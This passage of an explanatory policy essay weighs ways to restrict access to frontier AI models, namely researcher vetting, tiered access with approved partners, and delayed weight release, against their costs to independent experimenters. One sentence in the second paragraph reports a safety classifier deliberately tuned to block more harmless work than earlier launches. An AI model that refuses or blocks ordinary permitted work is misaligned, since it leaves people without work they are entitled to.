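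Requiring researchers to apply for access would work badly for the independent experimenters who are said to drive frontier progress. kaiokendev and bloc97 posted under pseudonyms and had no institution behind them, and the AI Dungeon players made their discoveries while playing a game. None of them could have told a committee in advance what they would discover. A nationality rule like the June order would also have excluded Peter Steinberger, the Austrian who built OpenClaw. OpenAI let researchers apply to keep Codex but didn't say who counted as a researcher, and any company that decides who is a legitimate researcher can turn away its critics. The Center for American Progress worries about the government having the same power.

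Labs can reduce these drawbacks by requiring vetting only for access to dangerous abilities. Anthropic did roughly this by selling Fable 5 to anyone and reserving Mythos 5 for approved partners, so an anonymous hobbyist can still pay to use the general model. However, this approach relies on a classifier that sometimes blocks harmless work, and Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's to block more harmless work than in any earlier launch.

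With delayed weight release, a developer offers a model through an API first and publishes the weights once testers have had time with it. Moonshot waited 11 days with K3, which is short for serious testing. A longer wait has a simple cost. If open models trail the frontier by four months and developers hold their weights back for another three, someone who needs the weights is

4 + 3 = 7 months

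behind. People who only need to send the model prompts lose nothing. People like bloc97, who changed how a model handles positions, would have to wait or use an older model.

Released weights cannot be recalled, even if the developer waits three months before releasing them. A fixed delay therefore mostly gives defenders time to patch their software, unless the developer tests the model at the end and is prepared to cancel the release. That time could help a lot if the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, but hardly at all if it is an ordinary one. Delays also work poorly if only one country imposes them. If American developers waited three months and Moonshot continued to wait 11 days, experimenters would download Moonshot's Kimi instead.
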